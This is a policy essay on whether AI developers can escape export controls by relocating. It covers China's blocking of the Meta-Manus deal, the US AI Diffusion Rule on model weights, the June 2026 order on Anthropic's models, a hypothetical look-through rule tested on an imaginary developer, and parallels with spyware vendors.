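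After the order, the AI developers Moonshot AI and StepFun and the self-driving company DeepRoute.ai were considering whether to unwind their offshore structures, Semafor reported. *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Beijing was also considering whether to require Chinese AI companies to get approval before accepting American investment. Chinese regulators have pressed companies to remove the foreign parent altogether, whereas the United States lets an inverted company keep its foreign parent but disregards that parent for tax.

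On June 1 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a regulation on overseas investment that took effect a month later. Reed Smith's *China strengthens oversight of overseas investment with new regulations on outbound investment* (2026) dates the regulation's approval to April 17, ten days before the Manus order. The case may still have influenced the text, because the commerce ministry had been investigating Manus since January.

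The regulation closes much of the gap that Manus had used. According to Freshfields' *PRC's First Overarching Outbound Investment Regulation*, transferring Chinese technology, intellectual property or data to a holding company in Singapore or the Cayman Islands counts as an overseas investment. If the transfer might affect national security, officials can review it before a foreign buyer appears. The regulation also restricts indirect transfers of technology. Pillsbury's *China Outbound Investment Regulations* lists fines, forced sales and limits on future investment among the penalties.

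A company in Manus's position might now be reviewed before its technology left China, while the government could still stop the transfer. Founders might respond by leaving earlier. Gordon suggests that some may set up abroad from the beginning, as American founders could do to avoid section 7874. Few American founders did, but by staying they gave up only a tax saving. A Chinese AI founder who stays may have to do without American investors, advanced chips and the chance to sell to a company like Meta.

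## US controls on model weights, 2025–2026

China reversed the sale of Manus without any rule on model weights. The United States has tried to control its developers' most powerful models more directly. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to send certain weights abroad, and an order in June 2026 barred all foreign nationals from two models made by Anthropic, the developer of Claude.

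Neither control is in force today, so a developer that left now would mainly be trying to avoid a future one. The benefit of leaving would depend on whether that control applied to the company, the weights, the chips or the model's users.

### Which weights needed a licence

The AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for unpublished weights was 10^26 computing operations. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts this at about ten times the level of models such as GPT-4. Under the rule (BIS 2025), a developer needed a licence to send covered weights to any other country, and so did anyone who then passed them on, even within the same foreign country.

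The threshold could rise over time because the rule did not cover a model trained with fewer operations than needed to match the most capable published model on widely used benchmarks. If matching that model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a developer could export an unpublished model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations without a licence, but not one trained with 4 × 10^26. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, developers could make this comparison themselves or ask BIS to do it.

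Restricting a model's weights achieves little when anyone can download an equally good model. But the test counted training operations, so a developer with unusually efficient training methods might have built a model that was better than any published one and still fell below the threshold.

Publishing the weights also exempted them from the rule. CSIS warned that this could push countries with limited access to American chips towards open models, where China was the most prolific contributor. An American developer that wanted to leave could have legally moved its weights abroad by publishing them, but doing so would have given its competitors the asset it hoped to take with it.

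### Who could receive the weights

The rule listed the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Canada, France, Ireland, Japan and Taiwan. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of these countries could receive covered weights without a licence if it stored them in a secure facility. The facility could be in an unlisted country, except Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. BIS would normally refuse licences for companies from unlisted countries.

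Suppose a Californian developer wants to send its weights to a customer:

| Customer | Where it stores the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| British company | London | No licence needed if the facility is secure |
| British company | Kuala Lumpur | No licence needed if the facility is secure |
| British company | Shanghai | Licence needed |
| Malaysian company | London | Licence needed and normally refused |

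The security standards required the company to keep the weights on machines that held no other organisation's data, and to limit how fast information could leave those machines. If a connection was fast enough to leak all the weights within six months, the company could offer access only through a narrow interface that it had checked for such leaks. For one terabyte of weights, that speed is only about 63 kilobytes a second.

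A developer would have gained nothing under these provisions by adding an Irish parent, because its American headquarters already qualified it to send weights to its own secure data centre in Ireland. A parent in Singapore, Switzerland or Austria might have made things worse, since none of them was on the list. Bermuda was not on the list either, so a Bermuda parent would have raised the same doubt about the meaning of "headquartered" as it does for chips.

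Under American export law, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. The BIS rule exempted permanent employees of companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in a listed country. A Chinese citizen on Anthropic's permanent staff in San Francisco could therefore have worked with covered weights without a licence.

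### Weights trained abroad on American chips

A developer might have tried to avoid the licence by training its next model abroad, so that it had no weights to export from the United States. BIS prevented this with a new version of the foreign direct product rule, which treated a data centre as a plant and the weights as its product. If a foreign data centre used advanced chips subject to US export law, covered weights trained there came under the same licensing system as weights trained in the United States.

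Under the rule, a developer that moved its legal home, managers and engineers from San Francisco to London and trained a new model there on Nvidia chips would still have needed US government permission to send the weights to a Malaysian company. The rule also covered modified versions made abroad, so the developer could not have avoided it by training the model a little further or compressing it.

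This part of the rule applied because of the chips, regardless of the developer's nationality or history. Section 7874 can reach a foreign company only if it acquires an American one, but the weights rule would have covered a British start-up with no American founders or owners if it trained a large enough model on these chips.

To escape the controls, a developer needed chips that American law did not reach. CSIS judged in early 2025 that the Chinese company Huawei was at least one to two generations behind Nvidia. The Commerce Department also warned in May 2025, according to Jenner & Block, that companies using certain advanced Chinese chips could face substantial criminal and administrative penalties.

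BIS also expected cloud providers to ask about exports when a company from outside the listed countries rented computing power to train a covered model. If the customer planned to export the weights and a licence was required, the provider had to apply for one or tell the customer that it had to apply.

### Half the computing power at home

Companies from the listed countries could apply for a general authorisation to install advanced chips in data centres across most of the world, without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, they had to accept limits on where they put their computing power.

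| Company's headquarters | Minimum share in the United States | Minimum share in all listed countries | Maximum share in any one unlisted country |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 75% | 7% |
| Britain | None | 75% | 7% |
| Singapore | Not eligible | Not eligible | Not eligible |

An American developer with 400,000 identical chips would have had to keep at least 200,000 of them in the United States and another 100,000 there or in allied countries. It could have put the remaining 100,000 elsewhere, but no more than 28,000 in any one country.

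If the developer had moved its headquarters to London, the 50% requirement would no longer have applied, and it could have put all its chips in Britain. The rule thus gave American companies a small reason to invert. A move to Singapore would have been much less attractive, because a Singaporean company needed a separate authorisation for each country, which capped it at the equivalent of about 320,000 H100 chips per country by the end of 2027.

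The 50% requirement applied only to American companies that wanted the general authorisation, and probably would not have constrained many of them. CSIS cites industry figures that the United States already had over half of the world's AI data-centre capacity, and the listed countries together had more than three-quarters. The 7% limit was a bigger problem for some companies. CSIS thought Oracle, an American software and cloud company, would probably exceed it with a planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia.

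Companies with the authorisation also needed permission to train a covered model outside the listed countries. This condition applied to their parents and subsidiaries too, so a developer could not avoid it by having a new foreign parent do the training. A developer could fine-tune a covered model outside those countries if this took no more than 25% of the operations used in the original training.

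### Eighteen months without enforcement

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler replacement. Jenner & Block reports that seven Republican senators had asked in April for the rule to be withdrawn, arguing that it would drive other countries to cheap Chinese technology.

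The announcement did not repeal the AI Diffusion Rule. GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect a year later. It also concluded that the announcement was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department had to submit to Congress. Members could then have used a special procedure to reject it. The department replied that it had only begun repealing the AI Diffusion Rule. GAO disagreed, because officials were already acting as if the AI Diffusion Rule were gone.

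The Treasury had made a similar mistake with its 36-month rule on inversions, which it put into effect before completing the required procedure. Companies had little reason to sue the Commerce Department, though, because it had removed a restriction rather than imposed one as the Treasury did.

BIS formally ended the weight controls on November 19, 2026, in its regulation on renting chips to Chinese companies. In the same regulation, it confirmed that it had never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. The repeal also ended the licence requirement for weights trained abroad, but the headquarters test for chips remains.

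### The order of 12 June 2026

The government's next attempt applied only to Anthropic. Since April, the company had been giving selected organisations access to its Mythos model so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. Many people worried that others might use such a model for hacking. By June, Anthropic had two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 had stronger safeguards against misuse.

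At 5:21 pm on June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive from the government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive cited "national security authorities" and ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail.

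The order banned users by nationality. It covered a French student in Boston, a British bank in London and an Indian engineer at Anthropic. The AI Diffusion Rule would have exempted the engineer if he or she was a permanent employee. The order did not affect foreign-born engineers who had become American citizens, and an American citizen living in Paris could in principle have kept using the models.

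The order also restricted the use of a model over the internet, which the AI Diffusion Rule had not done. Wiley notes that BIS had not traditionally treated such use as an export. The government may have relied on some other power to restrict access to Anthropic's models, but the company didn't identify one in its statement. The order lasted less than three weeks, so a court had little time to examine it.

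### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying. It did not explain why it couldn't block only foreigners, but checking nationality would have been difficult. A billing address or internet connection may show where customers are but not their nationality, and a company account may have thousands of users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality.

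Anthropic believed the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. By its account, officials had described a technique that amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a piece of software and fix its flaws. The company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. If so, the order did little to keep this ability from foreigners. But Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and it admitted that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

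The company complied with the order but objected to it. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a clear and fair process set out in law. It also warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop developers from releasing new models. In its statement, the company called the order a misunderstanding and promised to restore access, and it did not threaten to move abroad.

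### Withdrawal within three weeks

The government began to ease the directive on June 26, when it let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to a group of trusted American companies and agencies. On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the directive in another letter, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic was also working with the government to give more organisations access to Mythos, including international partners.

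A developer could also face restrictions without a formal order. According to Chatham House, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners in late June, reportedly at the government's request. Earlier that month, the president had issued an executive order asking developers to voluntarily submit models for 30 days of safety testing before release. Officials had reportedly wanted 90 days but shortened the period after lobbying.

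Earlier in 2026 the Department of War had also labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the first time an American company had received that designation, and the two were still in a legal dispute in July. A developer in this position might want to leave the US even if no rule on weights applied to it. But informal pressure is harder than a formal rule to escape by changing a legal address, because it depends on what the government can do to the company's business.

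### How allies reacted

The June order gave allied governments a reason to want advanced AI developers of their own. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos early that month after weeks of negotiations, and the order took it away within days. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice president for technology, called the cutoff "another wake-up call" for Europe.

Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, compares the reaction to the embargo with the one he saw as acting secretary of commerce in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance of internet traffic. President Obama reassured Americans that the program did not apply to US citizens. Foreign customers inferred that it applied to them, and many began looking for alternatives to American technology. Kerry argues that the embargo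 likewise treated allies as adversaries, while the Trump administration was trying to persuade them to buy American AI.

He also reports that 46 countries were putting public money into about 135 projects to build AI under their own control. Such a country might welcome an American developer, particularly one that had fallen out with Washington. But it would need to offer more than a friendly place to incorporate, because the controls of 2025 and 2026 mostly did not depend on where the company was incorporated.

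### What a foreign parent would have changed

Suppose an American developer had put its group under a foreign parent company while these controls applied, but left its managers, staff, chips and weights where they were.

| Control | What it followed | Likely effect of the new parent |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to send weights out of the United States | The weights | None |
| Choice of who could receive them | The recipient's headquarters and ultimate parent | None if the parent was in an allied country, possibly harmful elsewhere |
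| Licence for weights trained abroad | The chips | None |
| Half of computing power at home | The headquarters of a company with the general authorisation | Possibly an escape, if BIS accepted the new headquarters |
| June 2026 order | The nationality of Anthropic's users | None |

The inversion would have helped only with the fourth control, and even then BIS might have decided that the developer's headquarters was still in California. A real move could have made an order like the one in June hurt Anthropic more for as long as it still depended on models and servers in the United States. If the company had moved to London and hired mostly British staff, more of its employees would have been foreign nationals.

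Kerry wants Congress to replace these sudden policy changes with a law on reviewing advanced models. If the law covered only companies incorporated in the United States, developers could avoid it by moving their parent company abroad, as McDermott did in 1982 to avoid American tax. If it applied to anyone who trains or sells a powerful model in the country, a developer with a foreign parent would still have to comply unless it gave up its American data centres and customers.

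## A look-through rule for model weights, tested on four ways of moving

The American weight controls of 2025 and 2026 mostly did not depend on a developer's nationality, but a future control might apply to developers themselves. A government would then need a way to decide which developers still count as domestic. No government seems to have published a full look-through rule for this purpose, so the rule below is hypothetical. It combines the tests that tax authorities use.

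### A hypothetical rule

A developer that has trained a covered model in the United States would still count as American, wherever its parent company is, if at least one of these statements is true:

1. Its former shareholders hold at least 50% of the new parent because they held the developer's stock. Officials check this once, on the day of the move.
2. At least 25% of its researchers, or 25% of the computing power it uses, are in the United States. Officials check this every year.
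3. The executives who decide which models to train and who may have the weights work mainly in the United States. Officials check this every year too.

As long as the developer counts as American, it must follow the US control on model weights for all its covered models, including those it trains abroad after moving.

The 25% figure comes from the Treasury's test of business activity, which exempts a company from section 7874 if it has a quarter of its business in the new country. This rule instead uses the figure to keep a company covered if it has left a quarter of its researchers or computing power behind. Rented chips count in full because developers rent much of their computing power. The rule ignores sales because an online service can have customers anywhere.

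Officials check ownership only once because AI developers keep issuing new shares to raise money. If new investors received 15% of the parent every year, the old shareholders' stake would fall from 100% to 44% in five years. Under an annual ownership test, the company would then escape the rule even if nobody had moved.

China has come closest to a rule of this kind. In October 2026 its commerce ministry, MOFCOM, proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports, and told companies to register before exporting any of them. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026) requires registration when a company sells or licenses the technology abroad, and also when the technology's owner or "actual controller" becomes a foreign entity. The proposed limits cover models with more than two trillion parameters, or weights, but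 not models already published, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026).

In its answers to reporters, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), MOFCOM explains that an export depends mainly on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad counts as an export, although a company that uses its own cloud there can get a licence automatically. Letting foreigners use the model through an app does not count.

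China thus treats a change of owner as a kind of export, but the notice does not cover what the company later develops abroad. It may also not cover a move on paper, because a founder who puts a Cayman Islands company on top of the group and keeps control of it has arguably not changed the actual controller. The group would still have to register if it transferred the technology to the new company.

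### Four ways for one developer to leave

Larkspur is an imaginary AI developer in San Francisco, worth $900 billion, with 1,000 researchers and 500,000 chips. The United States has no general export control on model weights today, but in this example it has brought back the one from January 2025, including the foreign direct product rule for weights trained abroad. The table shows how the hypothetical look-through rule would apply to four possible moves.

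| Move | Tests that would catch it | What export law would cover anyway | What the government could do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| New foreign parent on paper | All three | Weights leaving the country, and weights trained abroad on controlled chips | Fine the company or prosecute its managers |
| Merger with a foreign company worth $300 billion | Activity, and owners at a 50% line but not at 80% | The same | The same, while the researchers stay |
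| Real move of staff, computers and weights | Owners only | The transfer itself, with broad exceptions for allies | Cut off chips and money, but not recover the weights |
| New company founded abroad by departing staff | None | Copied weights and new weights trained on controlled chips, but not general know-how | Refuse chips, and prosecute anyone it can reach who took weights |

If Larkspur only adds an Irish parent, its old shareholders own 100% of the group, and its researchers, chips and executives stay where they are. The rule clearly applies, but it adds very little to export law unless the group trains its next model on chips that American law does not reach.

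A merger is closer to the cases that troubled the Treasury. Suppose Larkspur, worth $900 billion, combines with a French company worth $300 billion under a French parent. Larkspur's shareholders receive 75% of the new company. The parent would be foreign under an 80% threshold, as in section 7874, but American under a 50% threshold. To get below 50%, Larkspur would need a partner worth more than $900 billion.

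Where the line is drawn matters less here than it did in tax because the activity test is a second check. If the French company has 500 researchers, two-thirds of the combined group's researchers are still in California. Larkspur could send its chief executive to Paris, which might defeat the management test, but it would also have to move or replace hundreds of researchers and most of its chips.

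A partner with a lot of cash and little business would create another problem. Suppose the $300 billion company is a Gulf investment group with $200 billion in cash and $100 billion in data centres. The ownership fraction is again 75%. If officials copied the Treasury's 2014 rule and ignored the shares backed by cash, the fraction would rise to 900/1,000, or 90%, which is above even the 80% line. AI developers need huge amounts of money, so a weight rule would probably need this provision from the start.

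But the rule could reach too far. The French company may have trained its own models in France, with French engineers, long before the merger. Under the hypothetical rule, it would need American permission to send those models' weights to some customers. Section 7874 has a similar effect on a foreign partner's income, but the French government might care much more about losing control over a model its army uses. A narrower rule could cover only models that Larkspur's staff or weights had contributed to.

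### When the company really leaves

Now suppose Larkspur moves its executives and 900 of its researchers abroad, along with the weights and nearly all of its computing power, leaving only 10% of its researchers in the United States. It no longer meets the activity and management tests, but it still meets the ownership test because its shareholders are the same. Unlike section 7874, the rule has no exception for a company with enough business in its new country, because the government most wants to prevent real departures.

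Whether export law would stop this move depends on the destination. Under the 2025 control, Larkspur could have kept its weights in its own secure data centre in London without a licence. Morrison Foerster does not list Britain among the countries for which the chip rules of November 2026 require a licence, so Larkspur could apparently ship its chips there too. A move to Abu Dhabi would be harder, because Larkspur would need licences for its chips.

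The order of the steps also matters. The 2025 control allowed the same kind of storage in most other countries, so Larkspur could have copied its weights to Abu Dhabi while it was still based in California and moved its headquarters later. Transferring the weights to anyone else would still have required a licence, but the United States would have had to enforce that requirement against a company whose people and files had already left.

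A model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 27 minutes. Officials might need months to establish who owned the new parent and where its researchers worked. A look-through rule would therefore have to require notice before a developer moved, much as China now requires companies to register before they export.

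In the last case, 40 researchers resign from Larkspur and found a company in Singapore. Larkspur's shareholders receive no stock in it in exchange for their shares, so the ownership fraction is zero. Some founders may have held Larkspur shares, but they own the new company because they started it. They also work in Singapore, so the activity and management tests don't apply either.

If the researchers take a copy of the weights, they break export law and probably commit theft. If they take only what they remember, a control on weights doesn't apply until they train a model large enough to fall under the foreign direct product rule. The company would still need chips, and sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore.

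The tax rules had the same gap for companies founded abroad, although few American founders used it. AI researchers have already left large companies to start their own, as when former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. Mistral would not count as American under any of the three tests. An origin test, like the one China apparently applied to Manus, might cover such a company if its founders had learned their trade in the United States, but it would also subject engineers to their old employer's export restrictions in every later job.

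### How spyware companies moved

Companies that sell spyware, software that secretly breaks into phones, have already tried several of these moves. Their product is also code they can copy across a border, and many governments restrict its export.

The Israeli company Quadream developed its spyware in Ramat Gan, near Tel Aviv. It needed no export licence from Israel's defence ministry because its parent company was in Cyprus, according to Globes' *NSO rival Quadream in talks with Moroccan gov't*. The arrangement closely resembles Larkspur's Irish parent, except that Quadream's foreign parent did let it avoid the home country's rule. A test based on where the developers worked would have treated Quadream as Israeli.

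Tech Policy Press gives a different account of the arrangement, in which Quadream itself founded a reseller, InReach, in 2017 to promote its product outside Israel and get around the European Union's export controls. In both accounts, Quadream kept its developers in one country and sold through another.

The foreign address did not protect Quadream for long. In early 2022, after a scandal over the use of spyware from NSO, Quadream's larger rival, Israel cut the number of countries companies could sell such products to from 102 to 37. Quadream told a labour court that the cut had caused a severe crisis across the industry, and in April 2023 it told its staff that it was closing, Globes reported. It had also lost business for other reasons, and American pressure on the industry was growing.

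Some of the industry's staff then made the fourth kind of move. Globes' sources believed that dozens of developers had left Israel for countries such as Greece, Cyprus, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, where they worked on competing products outside Israeli supervision. People in the industry had an interest in blaming the rules, and some of the developers left because of Israel's political crisis. Whatever the cause, such departures are hard to catch with any test of a company's nationality.

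Intellexa, which makes the Predator spyware, moved between countries more than once. Its Israeli founder, Tal Dilian, ran the business from Cyprus, then moved it to Greece after a scandal over data theft at Larnaca airport. According to ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, his associate Sara Hamou built a group of companies that reportedly stretched from North Macedonia to Ireland and shielded the business from regulators.

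The United States eventually targeted the people as well as the companies. In March 2024 the Treasury imposed sanctions on Dilian, Hamou and five companies. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, identified five more companies in the group that remained unsanctioned. In April 2024 the State Department said it had restricted visas for 13 people who were involved in the spyware trade or were family members of those involved.

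The think tank, whose data cover 435 companies, investors and other participants in 42 countries, describes moving corporate structures across borders as one of the market's main trends. Its sample includes only businesses with public records, so it can't show how common such moves are across the market. Companies connected to Israeli vendors made up 44% of the sample, which suggests that many stayed in Israel or at least kept a base there.

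The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) recommends that AI export policy track the executives and owners of restricted companies, since a new company name proves little. The think tank has also proposed making it harder for spyware vendors to leave a jurisdiction and reviewing them automatically after their ownership changes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Spyware Vendors' Nebulous Ecosystem Helps Them Evade Sanctions*. The second proposal is similar to China's new registration rule.

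The comparison fits small AI companies better than large ones. Quadream had 40 employees just before it closed, and a team of that size can work almost anywhere with ordinary computers. An AI group that only wanted to run a copied model would be in a similar position, because it would need far fewer chips than a developer training a new one.

### Unpaid tax and copied weights

A tax agency that gets a company's nationality wrong can correct the mistake later. Suppose Larkspur inverts and avoids $2 billion of American tax a year. If the IRS shows after three years that the parent was American all along, it can demand $6 billion plus interest, and it can seize Larkspur's American data centres if the company doesn't pay. The next year's tax comes due as usual.

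Weights are different because a fine does not bring back the copies. If Larkspur has given its weights to a foreign government, the American government may never learn how many copies exist. Publishing them is worse. Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

The loss may shrink with time. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026) write in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* that recent Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months. If so, a stolen American model might give a rival government something similar to what it would have had a few months later anyway. A criminal group without its own developers could gain much more. Whoever has the weights also needs chips to run the model and many more to train a better one, so a government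 that controls chips keeps some power over a developer that has left.

Inversions are also easier to prevent than transfers of model weights. Section 7874 doesn't have to forbid them, because most companies saw no point in going ahead once the tax saving was gone. Public companies also couldn't invert in secret, since they needed their shareholders' approval.

Treating a departed AI developer as American does not cancel its reward for leaving in the same way. If it left to sell to customers its government had forbidden, it can still sell to them unless somebody stops it, so the government has to rely on punishment. If the forbidden sales are worth $5 billion to the developer and it has a 50% chance of getting caught, a fine deters it only if the fine is higher than $10 billion and the government can collect it.

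Partial success is also worth less for weight controls than for anti-inversion rules. If the Treasury stops nine out of ten inversions of equal size, it protects 90% of the revenue at stake. A weight control that stops nine out of ten attempts to send the same model to a hostile government still leaves that government with the model.

The First Amendment may limit American controls on model weights in a way that it does not limit tax rules. It is unclear whether weights count as protected speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system for weights should include protections for speech either way. A look-through rule would face the same question, because it would extend the licence requirement to more companies.

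### A host country that wants the company

The United States did not need Ireland's help to apply section 7874, but once an AI developer has really moved, its old government would need another country to search data centres, question engineers or send suspects back for trial.

That country may want the company to stay. In June 2026, after the American order against Anthropic, Alexander Proell, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, asked the European Union to explore "the strategic establishment and participation" of the company in Europe. He offered legal certainty, market access and capital, but did not explain how the move would work, according to The Express Tribune's *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026).

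One letter from a small country is weak evidence of what Europe would do, and Proell acknowledged that people would doubt that it was possible. But a government that had just recruited a leading developer because of an American export order would be unlikely to help enforce the next one. The developer might also have to obey conflicting demands from two countries, for example if Austria wanted to use a model that the United States had told the company to withhold.

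### Whether a leading developer could leave the United States

Redwood Research argues that the leading American developers could not complete a real move against their government's wishes. If this is right, the third move in the table is mostly theoretical, at least for the United States.

Shipping advanced chips out of the country counts as an export even if the company that owns them doesn't sell them, and the president can tighten export rules without asking Congress. A leading developer would have to move millions of chips, far more than the few thousand that smugglers often move at a time. The government could also press chip manufacturers, which depend on American equipment and software, to stop supplying the developer after it left.

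The other obstacle is access to money. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law, the president can freeze assets and block transactions involving foreigners after declaring an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Nearly any relocation would involve such transactions, with foreign landlords, banks or suppliers. The developer could also lose access to every international bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States, and would then struggle to pay salaries.

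A developer could try to abandon its American assets and start again abroad. Redwood Research thinks the company would lose its competitive position unless it was already extremely far ahead. It also could not prepare in secret, because hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know. Redwood expects the US government to block a move to an allied country too, and mentions American pressure on European companies to obey sanctions against Iran.

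The argument is weaker for weights than for chips. Redwood Research writes that moving a company's intellectual property would be illegal, but since BIS repealed its weight controls in November 2026, no general rule has prohibited a developer from sending weights to London. The government could issue a new order overnight, as it did in June, but it would have to do so before the developer copied the weights abroad. AI developers also have ordinary business reasons to run their models in foreign data centres, so a transfer of weights would not necessarily look like preparation for leaving.

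The emergency law also has limits, since it does not let the president regulate "informational materials". Federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok, and a developer could argue that it covers weights too. Redwood Research considers a different problem, the recent court ruling against tariffs President Trump imposed under the same law. It replies that tariffs are taxes, whereas an order blocking a relocation would be an outright restriction. That seems a fair answer on tariffs, but it does not settle whether weights count as informational materials.

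Bloomfield and Gordon give a reason to doubt that the government would be as firm as Redwood Research expects. In 1960 the federal government paid for 65% of American research and development, and companies did not want to anger their largest backer. By 2024 its share was 19%, and federal purchases made up less than 1% of sales at companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet. Technology companies now have more freedom to resist export controls. The government has repeatedly relaxed its rules under pressure, and it withdrew its order against Anthropic after 18 days.

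Redwood Research has a good reply, at least on chips. When the government lets Nvidia sell chips to China, an American company keeps the profit. If a leading developer left, the country would lose a company that officials consider vital to national security and would get little in return. The episodes that Bloomfield and Gordon describe show that the government relents when a control hurts American business, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do to keep that business in the country.

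Another objection is that a company could move gradually, spending ten years building data centres and hiring abroad without ever announcing that it was leaving. Redwood Research expects this to cause a backlash too. A developer that kept using American cloud providers would also still depend on companies that had to obey Washington.

The commentator karimalmansour, in *The Global Compute Cartel*, likewise argues that moving a company's legal home does not free it from controls that follow the origin of its technology. He contrasts this with investment treaties, under which a company can often gain legal protection just by adding a Dutch or Luxembourg holding company. But he expects strict controls to encourage other countries to develop their own chips. If they succeed, the United States will have less control over a developer that has left.

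For the next few years, Redwood Research's conclusion seems right for a company that needs huge numbers of new chips. It is less convincing for a group that only wants to run a copy of an existing model. Redwood Research also infers that developers can't credibly use the threat of leaving to prevent regulation, and that keeping them in the country would be easier for the government than nationalising them.

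A look-through rule would then add least in the United States, where the government can already restrain a developer by limiting its access to chips and money. A country such as Britain or Canada has more reason to want the rule, because it can't cut off a developer's supply of chips. But it would have trouble enforcing the rule after a real move, particularly one to the United States. The rule would help such a country most when a developer changed its address but left its people at home, as Quadream did.
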